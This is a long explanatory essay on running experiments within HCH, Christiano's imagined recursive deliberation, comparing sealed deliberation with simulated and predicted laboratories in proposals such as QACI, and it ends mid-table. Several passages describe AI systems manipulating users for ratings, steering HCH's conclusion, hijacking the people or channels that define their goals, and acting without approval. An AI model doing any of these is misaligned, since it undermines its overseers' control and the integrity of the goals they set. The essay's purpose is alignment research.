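# Running real experiments from inside HCH, an imagined process of human deliberation

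## What HCH is and why experiments are a problem for it

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined process of deliberation in which a person answers a question with help from perfect copies of themselves, and every copy has the same kind of help. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), published the idea in January 2016. He offered it as a precise definition of a person's considered judgment, which is roughly the answer they would give if they could put as many copies of themselves on the problem as it needed.

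The copies in HCH exist only in its definition, so nothing they do changes anything outside it. This is no drawback for many questions, since a person can work through a chess endgame or find the hole in an argument just by thinking. Other questions depend on facts that nobody has gathered yet, and gathering them usually takes an experiment, which requires equipment, time and sometimes live animals. It is not obvious what should happen when one of the imagined people wants to run an experiment. Little published work addresses this problem directly, so much of the argument has to start from the definition.

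### The definition

Christiano later reposted his piece, *Humans Consulting HCH*, on the forum LessWrong under his username (paulfchristiano, 2018). It introduces a man called Hugh who has access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Each imagined copy working on a question is a node, and the nodes form a tree, with the original question at the top and smaller questions below it.

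*Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano's earlier essay on the same idea, illustrates this with a chess example in which nobody in the tree needs to play well. Hugh wants to know whether White can force a win from a certain position. He lists White's legal moves and, for each one, asks a copy whether White still wins with Black to play. If any copy answers yes, Hugh answers yes. The copies do the same for their own positions, and a copy looking at a checkmate just reports it.

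It helps to write the process as a recursion. Let H(q, J) stand for the answer the person gives to question q when they can consult J, where J is any rule that returns an answer to every question. Then:

HCH_0(q) = H(q, no machine)

HCH_n(q) = H(q, HCH_(n-1)), for n = 1, 2, 3, ...

HCH_0 is the person's unaided answer. HCH_1 is their answer when they can consult unaided copies of themselves, HCH_2 is their answer when those copies can also consult unaided copies, and so on. The post doesn't number the levels this way. The closest thing there is a comment by Rafael Harth, who wrote a similar recursion for a variant that runs on a prediction algorithm. Ought is a research organisation that studies how to divide hard questions among many people. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* caps the total number of calls to the human worker and treats HCH as the case with no cap.

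### Too many solutions

Christiano's own version has no bottom level. It requires a rule J such that J(q) = H(q, J) for every question q, so the machine must answer as Hugh would while using that same machine. Mathematicians call such a J a fixed point because the process leaves it unchanged.

A reader of the post, cousin_it, objected that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if a "universal answer" brainwashed whoever read it into giving the same answer, a machine that always returned it would satisfy the definition. Christiano had already considered this possibility in *Implementing our considered judgment*, where he called the answer a virus. He thought such an extreme case was unlikely, partly because a person can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't answer those with a virus.

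Two made-up Hughs show that the difficulty doesn't depend on brainwashing. A lazy Hugh passes every question to the machine and repeats its answer. For him the condition is J(q) = J(q), which every machine satisfies. A contrary Hugh answers every yes-or-no question with the opposite of the machine's answer. No machine with definite answers can imitate him, though one that tosses a fair coin can. Christiano's essay covers this second case, noting that if J may answer at random, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the solution is unique or good.

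Christiano agreed with cousin_it that specifying the person does not specify HCH unless the questions are well-founded, meaning that every chain of sub-questions eventually ends. He added that if a bad solution exists, someone has to do the work of ruling it out.

A depth limit achieves much of this. The person determines HCH_0, HCH_0 determines HCH_1, and so on, so there is exactly one HCH_n for each n. Lazy Hugh has no machine at level 0, so he has to give his own answer there (perhaps "I don't know"), and every higher level repeats it. The virus also loses its circular support, because at the lowest level where it appears, somebody must have written it without having read it first. That can still happen, since a node that searches through millions of candidate answers may find one that is persuasive and false. Christiano also raises this risk in the essay, and no depth limit removes it.

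The limit also doesn't ensure that the answers settle as n grows. Contrary Hugh's answer flips between yes and no with every level added. But if every chain of sub-questions ends within n steps, further levels make no difference, and HCH_n agrees with every fixed point of the unbounded version. This holds only if Hugh doesn't behave differently because he knows how deep in the tree he is. Richard Kennaway, another commenter, asked whether the Hugh at the bottom knows that he is at the bottom, and the post contains no answer.

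### The definition, an AI that reasons about it, and a scheme that approximates it

People use the name HCH loosely, which matters for experiments. Strictly, HCH is a definition. Like "the best move in this position", it specifies an answer whether or not anyone finds it.

An AI can reason about what HCH's definition implies without carrying out the process. Paul Christiano calls this "P's prediction of HCH", where P is some prediction algorithm, and warns against confusing it with HCHᴾ. In HCHᴾ, P predicts what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ itself, so each prediction depends on other predictions rather than on the ideal HCH. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to predict less well in general but to be easier to implement.

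Amplification and distillation is a training scheme that aims at the same target. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested a version with a human expert and a model. In the amplification step, the expert breaks a question into sub-questions, the model answers those, and the expert combines the results into an answer. In the distillation step, the model learns to predict the answers that it and the expert produce together. The improved model then helps the expert with the next batch of questions, and the cycle repeats.

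If a first model imitates the unaided person perfectly, it computes HCH_0. The person with that model's help computes HCH_1, and a second model that imitates the pair perfectly computes HCH_1 on its own. Each round of perfect imitation adds one level to the recursion. Real imitation is imperfect, and Hubinger (2020) states in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that the scheme reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

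The evidence from the 2018 experiments is narrow. Christiano and colleagues used five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and replaced the human with a hand-coded algorithm. The models learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to break a problem up, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved problems. This is encouraging about whether the training method works, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiments didn't test whether people can break up messy real questions.

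Only the reasoning AI and the training scheme exist in the real world. The AI runs on a physical computer, and the people who take part in training could phone someone to order an experiment. A node in HCH can't contact anyone in the real world, so "HCH ran an experiment" can't be literally true there. Somebody who says it must mean that an AI or a trainer arranged a test, or that the definition of HCH contains an imagined one.

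### Why anyone would defer to HCH

It is hard to state directly what an AI should value, and an AI that pursues a slightly wrong statement can go badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that maximises its users' reported satisfaction and might manipulate them into giving high ratings. One response is to describe the goal indirectly, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The Effective Altruism Forum's short reference entry *Indirect normativity* describes this as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

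"Idealized conditions" is a vague phrase, and HCH is one attempt to make it exact, continuing a project Christiano began with *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The AI is then instructed to find out how HCH would answer "What should the machine do?" and to do that.

The argument for trusting such an answer is that the right answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many related ones, and a person would judge better if they could learn all of those first. In HCH they can, and they can also ask how best to approach the question or what they have overlooked. When they reach a fixed point, another round of the same reflection would not change their view, which is what philosophers mean by reflective equilibrium.

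An obvious worry is that the person at the nodes may not know what to ask. Christiano points out that a four-year-old with access to their own considered judgment would have nothing sensible to say about political economy for this reason. He thinks there is a good chance that an adult with a few days per question is past that threshold, but he offers no proof. He acknowledged that HCH has plenty of problems, but he knew of nothing better.

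### Sixty fish

Suppose a government wants to know whether to ban a certain fishing method, and it has an AI that will report, as well as it can, what HCH would answer. The node at the top of the tree splits the question into three: how many fish the method catches, what the crews would do for a living after a ban, and whether the fish feel pain when the gear catches them. The node that receives the last question asks others about the species' nerves and earlier studies, and finds too little evidence to decide. It wants a trial on 60 fish. Thirty would get a small injury and a painkiller, thirty would get the same injury and a dose of salt water, and an observer would note how soon each group went back to feeding. A difference between the groups wouldn't prove that fish suffer, but it would shift this node's answer, and perhaps the one at the top.

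*Humans Consulting HCH* leaves open whether a node may run an experiment. Christiano gives Hugh a machine but doesn't specify how long Hugh has, what room he is in, or what the room contains.

The person has more freedom in the earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*. They have a few days and all the normal tools, and may write programs, consult a friend or run an experiment. But Christiano also holds the person and their environment fixed, so the same two days start over for each new question. Whatever one node does to its fish, the other nodes start with the fish unhurt. This prevents the nodes from interfering with one another, which Ought says would happen if each worker in the tree had direct access to a world that changes as people act on it.

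It also means that both the experiment in the essay and its fish are imagined. The fish's behavior depends on how somebody has specified the imagined environment, and it is far from clear that the specification contains the fact the node needs. A trial on real fish would supply that fact, but it would hurt sixty animals to find out whether hurting them matters. It would also be ordered by a process that, by definition, has no effects.

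Christiano saw part of this problem. He gave the example of the weight of Mars, which no one can work out by reflection without the measurements. He doubted that this was much of a drawback. If HCH is asked what the machine should do and the facts are missing, the right answer may be to run an experiment, which the machine would have had to do under any definition because it can't get the result any other way. That is a good reply when the experiment is HCH's final answer, such as to hold off on the ban and test 60 fish first. But it doesn't help a node in the middle of the tree, which needs the result to finish its own answer, before HCH has produced a final answer for the machine to act on.

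There are at least four views about what to do with that node's request. On the strictest view, the node gets no trial and must reason from the data the deliberation started with, however limited. On the second, the node can run the trial, but only inside the imagined world, where it observes imagined fish. On the third, an AI model predicts what the trial would show, and people run a few real trials to check the model's predictions. On the fourth, people run the trial for real after a round of deliberation ends, and a new round starts with the result added to the data.

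## The view that the deliberation should reason only from the data it is given

On the strictest view, somebody fixes the person, the question and a body of data before HCH starts. The data could include every paper ever published on the nerves of fish. Once HCH starts, it receives no further input and affects nothing outside itself until it gives its answer.

The main reason to have the people deliberating reason only from the data they are given is that an AI will act on their answer. The rule still seems strange for people who are supposed to be thinking under ideal conditions.

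### The case for taking no input

Suppose an AI's goal is to do whatever HCH concludes it should do. The AI is supposed to make the world match that conclusion, for example by enforcing a ban on the fishing method, but not to control the conclusion itself. If it could control the conclusion, it would have an easier way to succeed when a ban looked hard to enforce, because it could make HCH decide against one.

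If HCH lets nothing in from outside, the AI can't control the deliberation. People who worry about a dangerous AI often suggest keeping it in a box, cut off from the outside world. Sealing HCH puts the people in the box instead and leaves the AI outside. An experiment breaks the seal because its results come from outside. In the fish trial, the node sees only a report, and the AI may well have run the trial or written the report.

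The people inside could also expose themselves to the AI's influence. If they have powerful computers, they might simulate the AI to see what it would do with each answer they are considering, and the simulated AI might influence them as well as a real one could. Once they understand AI well enough, such a simulation might be safe and even useful, because they need to foresee how the AI will act on the instructions they choose. So the rule against simulating it makes more sense as an early precaution than as a permanent one.

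Sealing HCH also keeps its answer definite. With a depth limit, the person, the data and the question together determine what HCH concludes (or, if the nodes toss coins, how likely each conclusion is). Two AIs that work from the same definition ten years apart are therefore looking for the same thing. If a node's answer depends on a real trial, it also depends on who ran the trial, which fish they used and what year it was. Christiano's main claim for his 2012 formalization of indirect normativity was that it had this kind of precision. To his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

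An AI can also start using a definite answer before it can calculate it. Even a weak AI could guess that HCH wouldn't approve of torture, and it could refine its guesses as it improved. It could study real people to learn how they reason, because the restriction to given data applies to the deliberation and not to the AI that estimates its result.

Acting only once also has advantages. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The control problem*, a reader defends what they call one-shot alignment against the worry that an AI's actions will have side effects that feed back into it unpredictably. In this design, the first AI takes a single action, probably creating another AI, and receives no observations afterward. It therefore doesn't have to cope with a complicated world at the outset and can make its one action very robust. The same reasoning applies to a sealed HCH, which has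 no earlier actions to disturb its later thinking. The drawback is that the one action has to be good enough without feedback to correct it.

### How much thinking can do without new data

Let D be everything the deliberation starts with, including whatever the person already remembers. Let W be a fact about the world, in this case whether the fish feel pain, and let A be HCH's answer. In a sealed deliberation, A depends only on D and perhaps on some coin tosses that have nothing to do with fish. Once D is fixed, only the coins can change the answer, and the coins fall the same way whether or not the fish feel pain. So

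P(A | W, D) = P(A | D)

and therefore

I(A; W | D) = 0.

The left side of the second line is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much an ideal reasoner who already had D would learn about W from A. It is zero no matter how many nodes HCH has or how long they think.

Some invented numbers show what this means in practice. Suppose the best possible use of D gives a 70% probability that the fish feel pain, and HCH has to answer yes or no. If it says yes with probability s, its chance of being right is

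0.7s + 0.3(1 - s) = 0.3 + 0.4s.

This is highest when s = 1, at 70%, so no way of thinking about D can produce a correct verdict more often than that.

Now suppose somebody runs a trial that gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not the fish feel pain. There are four possible outcomes:

| | The fish feel pain | The fish don't feel pain |
|---|---|---|
| The trial indicates pain | 63% | 3% |
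| The trial indicates no pain | 7% | 27% |

After a positive result, the probability of pain is 63/66, or about 95%. After a negative result, it is 7/34, or about 21%. Following the trial makes sense either way, and the verdict is then right 63% + 27% = 90% of the time. The trial raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, which more thinking alone could not have done.

But the trial has to be accurate enough to change the verdict. If it gives the right result a fraction t of the time, a negative result outweighs the earlier evidence only when 0.3t is greater than 0.7(1 - t), so t has to be above 0.7. If the trial were right 65% of the time, the best verdict would still be yes whatever it showed, and thirty fish would have gone through the injury without a painkiller for nothing. The feeding trial could easily be that inaccurate, because a painkiller might change a fish's appetite for reasons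 unrelated to pain.

The trial could change the probability without changing the decision. Suppose that letting the fish suffer would be more than about four times as bad as a needless ban. Then the ban is the better choice even after a negative result from the 90% trial, since a 7% chance of the worse mistake outweighs a 27% chance of the milder one. A sealed HCH that reports "70%, so ban it" would lose nothing here by skipping the trial. A defender of sealing can fairly say that many requests for experiments would be like this one, where the node is curious about something that wouldn't change what anyone should do.

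The calculation also assumes that people use the data ideally, which they may be far from doing. A person who misread the existing studies might confidently answer no and be right only 30% of the time. If consulting copies of himself led him to correct the mistake, his chance of being right would rise from 30% to 70%, twice the gain from the trial. On a mathematical question, ideal reasoning would give the right answer 100% of the time without any experiment.

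The short story *That Alien Message* imagines how much a very capable civilization could learn from very little data. People study a message in the form of a grid, encouraged that physicists have tested whole theories with small differences in particle mass and that cryptographers have deciphered shorter messages. Years later they still have two leading theories: that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules. They run the automata on their largest computers and get nothing they can decode. A story can't establish how much anyone could learn from real data, but this one illustrates how people might learn far more than seems possible and still not have settled by thinking which of two theories is right.

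How much the deliberation loses by reasoning only from the data it is given depends on how much of the evidence people have already used. If biologists have drawn most of the available conclusions from the studies of fish, a decent trial would teach them much more than another year of thought. If those studies contain patterns that nobody has noticed, the year of thought could teach them more. Nobody has measured this loss for HCH, and it presumably varies widely between questions.

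Some knowledge is also hard to put into D. A vet who has handled fish for thirty years may recognize a distressed one at a glance without being able to explain how. If the person in HCH is somebody else, the deliberation has her published papers but not her ability to spot distress. The copies might rebuild this skill from scratch if it depended only on reasoning, but they can't if it came from handling fish.

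### Answering with a plan

A defender of HCH can reply that neither HCH nor amplification was ever supposed to contain facts about the world. A model that has had no contact with the world can be expected to lack knowledge that only such contact could give it. Amplification should produce a good policy, meaning a rule that takes in whatever data exist and returns what to do. It should be judged by how well it handles new data it is given.

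This reply helps even a node in the middle of the tree. The node that wanted the trial can answer, without waiting for a result, that the probability of pain is 95% if the trial comes out positive and 21% if it comes out negative. The node above can work out what follows in each case, and the top node can finish with a plan: run the trial, ban the method if the result is positive, and allow it otherwise. The deliberation stays sealed, and real fish are involved only in the trial that the plan recommends.

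Plans of this kind grow quickly. If twenty nodes each want one yes-or-no trial, a complete plan must cover 2^20 (1,048,576) combinations of results. This is still possible in principle, because HCH has no shortage of imagined labor. But an AI that had to estimate such a plan would probably find it easier to wait for the actual results and ask only about those, which amounts to carrying out the policy one step at a time.

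In the LessWrong discussion *An argument against indirect normativity*, a commenter defends a proposal similar to HCH on the ground that the deliberators could notice any problem we can notice now, so the serious problems would be the ones that can't be solved at all. The commenter was writing about the danger of losing out to a more skilful bargainer, but missing data is also such a problem if HCH has to give a final verdict on the fish. Its members can notice that they lack the data and still be unable to get it. If HCH may answer with a plan instead, they can tell the AI to get the data first.

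An unconditional verdict can also force the AI to act on a conclusion it knows is mistaken. Suppose a sealed HCH answers "ban the method" based on its 70% estimate, and a year later the AI finds overwhelming evidence that these fish feel nothing. Because its instructions are to do what HCH concluded, the AI would still have to enforce the ban. The answer "ban the method if the fish feel pain" avoids this, because the AI can use what it learns to decide whether the ban applies.

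A deeper objection to a sealed goal is that no one can supply a complete map of the world, or of human values, in advance. On this view, making observations has to be part of the solution from the start. A plan partly answers this objection, since "ban the method if the fish feel pain" refers to a fact without containing it. But a plan made in advance covers only the results that somebody thought of. Suppose the painkiller makes the fish swim in tight circles and ignore food for a week. That could be a sign of pain, a side effect of the drug, or something biologists have no word for yet. The plan doesn't cover this result because it has entries only for "sooner" and "no sooner".

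HCH's defenders could add a general clause telling the AI to ask HCH again, with the new observations included in the question. This is sensible, and each new deliberation could still be sealed. But it concedes most of the objection, because the AI would then need a procedure for collecting observations and putting them to HCH, and safety would depend on that procedure as well as on the seal.

### Whether questions of value need new experience

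So far the missing information has been a fact about fish, but the ban also raises questions of value, such as how much a fisherman's way of life matters. John Stuart Mill would have doubted that a sealed deliberation could settle these by reflection alone. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that people find out which ways of living are good partly by trying them, in what he called "experiments of living". His own youth was something like one. He grew up committed to Jeremy Bentham's program of reform, but at twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, and realized that he wouldn't. He fell into a depression that Wordsworth's poetry later helped to lift. It's hard to see how he could have learned from Bentham's books that achieving the reforms wouldn't make him happy.

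Philosophers have argued about a closely related question. Many think that what is good for a person depends on what the person wants, but people want things for bad reasons. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. He also points out that someone might love pineapple and not know it. The usual remedy is to ask what people would want if they knew more. In Peter Railton's version, which Rosati (1995) discusses in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were "fully and vividly informed" about their situation and reasoned without mistakes. Rosati describes this as lifting people out of their limited perspectives into an unlimited, bird's-eye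 one.

HCH relies on a similar picture, since it keeps the person's character and gives them more help in thinking. Loeb (1995) explains why the picture is attractive. People who knew everything could still care about different things, so it seems possible to perfect someone's knowledge without changing their motives. Loeb nevertheless concludes that full-information theories are untenable.

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) also argues that the approach is unworkable. The writer gwern sets out the structure of Sobel's argument in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*. The argument concerns how the ideal adviser gets to know the lives he has to compare. Suppose a twenty-year-old will either go to sea on a fishing boat or, if the ban goes ahead, work in a cannery. An adviser who has lived neither life may be missing something that only living it would reveal. If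 he lives both, first at sea and then in the cannery, he will remember the sea while he works in the cannery, so he won't be leading the life that the young man would lead. If he forgets the sea before he starts at the cannery, he may judge the cannery one way at the end of his time there and another way at the end of his time at sea, and the approach needs some way to decide between the two judgments.

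HCH is worse off than this adviser in one respect. Each of its nodes has only a few days, so none of them lives either life. They can read what fishermen and cannery workers have written, and one node can compare the reports of two others. But a node who has spent his days reading about the sea doesn't remember what another node read about the cannery, so something like the forgetful adviser's problem comes up again when their reports disagree.

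Sobel (1998), in *Sumner on welfare*, holds that a preference isn't informed until the person truly appreciates what it is a preference for, which suggests that reading a description may not be enough. Anton Tupa takes the opposite view in a 2006 dissertation that gwern summarizes. He thinks an adviser could assess a life perfectly well from facts about it, and he doubts that knowing what something is like has much to do with evaluating it. If Tupa is right, a sealed deliberation with a good library has most of what it needs. The pineapple is a difficult case for him, because someone could read a great deal about its flavor and still not know whether they would enjoy it.

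The most helpful reply for HCH comes from gwern, who rejects the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake. He argues that any agent with any moral theory can run into a question it can't answer, such as whether a bomb will go off when its trigger depends on a computation nobody can predict. An argument that rules out an adviser for this reason would also rule out everyone else. Once the adviser is allowed some mistakes, it can also work with incomplete information. Mark Murphy had made a similar point in a paper gwern quotes, saying that a theory that requires less information might avoid the criticism.

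Ordinary judgments seem to support this. A commenter on gwern's post imagines Alice, who spends her one day of life reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. The commenter easily judges Alice's life to be better. Another reader answers that being able to tell whether one simple computer program will stop doesn't mean you can tell for every program. Both are right, but the first point is probably more useful for HCH. To act, the machine needs to avoid clearly bad lives like Bob's and to have some way to mark two lives as too close to rank, but it doesn't need to rank all possible lives. A third commenter thinks an account of well-being could reasonably leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as a definition of baldness can leave it undecided whether some people are bald.

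More experience can also do harm. Murphy (1999) reports Sobel's worry that people can value things as they do partly because of limits that full information would remove. A person who had lived ten thousand lives might find the young man's hopes for a boat of his own too small to care about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the goals used to judge someone's life shouldn't be completely alien to that person's own. This counts in favor of sealing, because a Hugh who takes part in a long series of experiments in living might come back with better-informed views that are no longer Hugh's.

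How much this matters depends on whether HCH's answer is meant to discover a fact or to settle it. A commenter on gwern's post quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who compares idealization to looking after a watch. It makes sense to keep the battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Whether fish feel pain doesn't depend on HCH's answer, so HCH has an obvious reason to gather more data about it. But HCH's answer may determine whether a fisherman's life is worth protecting, as far as the machine is concerned. In that case, more experience would change the answer without making it more correct, and a defender of experiments has to explain why the later answer should replace the earlier one.

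The pineapple case falls between the two. Hugh doesn't know whether he would like it, but unlike the pain of the fish, the answer depends largely on his own tongue and brain, which the definition of HCH already includes. He can't find out by thinking alone, but he could by tasting a pineapple if there were one in the room he starts in and whoever specified the room got the taste right.

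## The view that experiments can take place inside the imagined world

On the second view, the people in the deliberation have a whole imagined world, not just a library. It includes laboratories and fish tanks, and they can run any experiment they like in it. The experiments harm no real fish, and the deliberation stays sealed off from the real world.

The value of such a trial depends on what makes the imagined fish behave as they do. Three published proposals define an AI's goal by what imagined people would decide, and give those people some kind of world to work in. Each implies a different setting for experiments, though none is mainly about them.

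### A brain connected to an unlimited computer

Christiano's 2012 formalization of indirect normativity defines a number between 0 and 1, and the AI's goal is to maximize it. The essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* reduces the proposal to a mathematical model of one human brain and a specified environment for it. The environment contains a computer with unlimited speed and memory.

Suppose people scan Hugh's brain. The definition selects a mathematical model that explains the scans and connects that model to the computer, so that the modeled Hugh can write programs and read their output. He thinks for as long as he likes, then has the computer return a number. As with HCH, nobody has to run any of this.

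Christiano expected the modeled person to begin by creating an extremely pleasant place to work and finding some company. The person could create copies of himself, software models of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. One reader worried that he would start by creating an attractive companion and put off the real work forever.

The laboratory in this design is a program, so Hugh needs simulated fish to put in it. He would do better to get them by simulating entire worlds than by writing a model of a fish from memory. If he wrote the model, he would have to decide for himself how an injured fish behaves, and the trial would only repeat his guess. With an unlimited computer, he could run a vast number of programs that might describe a universe, keep the ones that produce a planet like the one he remembers, and take his fish from its seas. These fish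 would have evolved inside the simulation, so its physics would determine how soon they go back to feeding, without anyone having programmed their behavior.

Hugh could use this laboratory to settle any question whose answer follows from what he already knows, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe. But many simulated worlds would match his memories equally well, and the fish in them could differ. He can't find out which of these worlds he came from by running more simulations, so the laboratory can bring him up to the information limit on a sealed deliberation but not past it.

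Hugh may also be unwilling to simulate an ocean with fish in it, because he would have to simulate a history full of suffering to get one. Another early reader thought no moral person would do that. The trial raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If Hugh hesitates to injure sixty real fish because they might feel pain, he has the same reason to hesitate over sixty accurately simulated ones.

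The AI has a different problem, because it runs on an ordinary computer and can only guess what Hugh's laboratory would show. A critic illustrated this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from a file but nobody can feasibly turn back into the file. Suppose the definition contains only the hash of Hugh's brain scans, with an instruction to search for the scans that produce it. It still specifies the same Hugh and the same final number, but an AI that had only this definition couldn't work out even that Hugh would object to torture. Christiano suggested that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or simply ask them. That is reasonable for Hugh's opinion of torture, which plenty of people could report, but it wouldn't give the AI the result of a fish trial that hasn't happened.

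### Delegating to people the AI expects to exist

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), begins with an AI that predicts the real world. Its example is a security system that guards a diamond. The system takes in a camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera, so people need to be able to ask whether the diamond is really still there. The report suggests that honest answers to narrow questions like this may be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very powerful AI.

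An appendix to the report uses such predictions for a new version of indirect normativity. The AI predicts possible futures in which people lead ordinary lives under its protection, which is meant to guard against subtle manipulation as well as force. Hugh chooses one of these future people to judge in his place. That person chooses someone further in the future, and so on until the last person judges what should happen.

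A laboratory in this design is the AI's prediction of an ordinary laboratory. If Hugh wants a trial on fish, he can delegate to someone in a future where a university has run it. That person may have read the report and talked to the vet who looked after the fish. The result in the report is also the AI's prediction.

Hugh could misuse this freedom without noticing. If he can choose a successor based on the trial's result, he can delegate the judgment to someone who has read a positive report, which amounts to choosing the result himself. To keep the trial fair, he would have to delegate to whoever reads the report, whatever the result.

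Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment for many years, asked Christiano what this version was meant to improve on. Christiano answered that an AI might become able to acquire power without being able to reason about anything as abstract as the 2012 definition. But any AI that seeks power has to predict the real future, and the new version also relies on predictions about people that should be easy for such an AI. A smaller worry of his was that the person with the unlimited computer lives so differently from any real person that he might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

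Dai doubted that the predictions would stay easy. Each person in the chain might choose a successor in a future the AI considers unlikely. If ten people in a row each choose a successor whose future has a one-in-ten chance of following from the previous one, the AI has to predict a person in a world with a probability of one in ten billion. Such a world may contain strange things, and an AI can become powerful without ever learning to predict it.

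Christiano's answer was to delegate only to people very similar to those who will actually exist. He said that very alien humans scared him, partly because they might behave strangely and partly because the AI would find it hard to reason about them. He also said that the AI would reason about the future people very abstractly and couldn't predict any of their statements in detail.

That is a serious limitation for a laboratory. An AI that can't predict what a person will say next year probably can't predict when the twelfth fish will start to feed. It might predict only that somebody runs a trial and that biologists become more confident afterward. If the answer depends on something unexpected, such as the fish swimming in circles, a prediction this coarse won't include it.

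### A question that Hugh might have found

In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Tamsin Leake focuses on the past instead. The dialogue uses characters from the anime series *Evangelion*, and QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

A computer generates a very large file of random data, and Hugh looks at it. He finds only noise. If he had found a question, he would have thought about it and saved his answer in a second file. Later, somebody launches an AI whose goal depends on what Hugh would have written if the first file had contained a request for an action that saves the world.

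The interval is the time Hugh has to answer, and it ends before anyone launches the AI, so the AI can't tamper with him during it. An AI that asked living people what they wanted could hijack them, or the channel through which they reply, to get whatever answer made its job easiest.

One interval is too short for such a large question, so Hugh's answer becomes the question in another copy of the same interval. This continues until one of the Hughs says he has finished and gives a mathematical rule for scoring the AI's possible actions. The process closely resembles a version of HCH in which each node passes its work to one other node. Leake thinks of it as a way to implement coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

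Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, turn the idea into mathematics. Let b be the random file and w the state of the world that contains it. They look for a rule g that rebuilds this world with any other file of the same length in place of b. The rule has to give back the original world when it gets the original file, so

g(b) = w.

If q is a question, then g(q) is the world in which Hugh finds q on his screen. The answer to q is a file with a special signature that appears in the future of g(q).

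Many rules could fit, because the mathematics doesn't specify how a computer physically stores a file. Leake and Persson give more weight to rules that are simple and quick to run, and to those whose altered worlds share more of their past with the original. They also prefer matches that are close in time, so that an attacker can't easily plant a copy of b somewhere else and answer in Hugh's place. Some details are still tentative, and a badly chosen rule could insert the question in a way nobody intended.

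QACI gives Hugh the most realistic laboratory of the three. If he finds a question about fish, he can phone the biology department and drive over to test the fish that were in its tanks that morning. The result is whatever those fish would have done, and they would feel pain if real fish do. So the definition refers to the fact that Hugh lacks, which the data in a sealed deliberation doesn't contain.

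However, the trial has to fit into the interval, so if Hugh has one day, he can't watch the fish for a week. Another interval doesn't help, because it starts on the same morning with the fish unhurt. Hugh can pass on his notes (up to a gigabyte in one worked example) but not a partly recovered fish.

Hugh's usual world also includes accidents. A critic pointed out that in one of millions of intervals, a truck might hit the person meant to answer, or a coffee cup might fall on the keyboard and type nonsense that the AI mistakes for mathematics. Somebody else in the imagined world might even build a dangerous AI that takes over the answer file. One suggested precaution is to give each of a thousand copies of the person a slightly different version of the question and ignore any garbled answers. That should deal with such accidents, but a dangerous AI could take over the copies too.

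Another problem is that an exact calculation of Hugh's answer would have to start at the beginning of the universe. Leake replies that anybody can sensibly guess whether a character called Shinji is more likely to be thinking about his dad or the pope's uncle, even though the exact answer depends on the whole history of the universe up to Shinji. *The formal goal is a pointer* similarly defends QACI by arguing that the goal only has to point to human values, which a very capable AI would learn anyway. Both arguments are convincing for things that leave plenty of evidence, as Hugh's values do, but the AI has to infer the result of a trial that nobody ran from other things it knows about fish, because the trial itself left no evidence.

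At first the AI may not know much. Leake and Persson plan to give it a fixed set of observations that would probably include Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet. As in one-shot alignment, it would then act only once, and Leake expects it to launch a better AI. That second AI could gather more evidence, and it might decide that the best way to learn what the imagined fish would have done is to test real ones. The test would then hurt sixty real fish without the approval of anyone in the deliberation.

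### What an imagined result adds

In all three designs, then, the AI has to fill in the result of a trial from its own beliefs. Take the same numbers as before, a 70% chance of pain and a trial that is right 90% of the time. If the AI imagines the trial over and over in proportion to these beliefs, the result is positive 66% of the time and negative 34% of the time. People again put the probability of pain at 63/66 after a positive result and 7/34 after a negative one, so the average of their conclusions is

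0.66 × 63/66 + 0.34 × 7/34 = 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70.

This is the figure the AI started with, and the same thing happens with any other numbers. If W is a fact and r is a possible result of a trial, then adding up over all the results gives

Σ P(r) P(W | r) = P(W).

So the imagined trials show what people would conclude after each result. They don't show which result is true.

It would be worse to imagine a single trial and treat its result as real. The imagined result is positive 66% of the time whatever real fish feel, so a verdict that follows it is right with probability

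0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3 = 56.4%.

Hugh would do better to skip the trial and say yes, which is right 70% of the time. He would also be badly overconfident, because he would expect a trial like this to make him right 90% of the time.

Repeating the trial makes the overconfidence worse. After fifty trials in one imagined world, Hugh would be almost certain whether the fish there feel pain. But the AI would have put him in a world with painful injuries 70% of the time and in one with painless injuries 30% of the time, whatever is true of the real fish. His verdict would be right about the real fish 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

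| What Hugh bases his verdict on | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| The original data | 70% |
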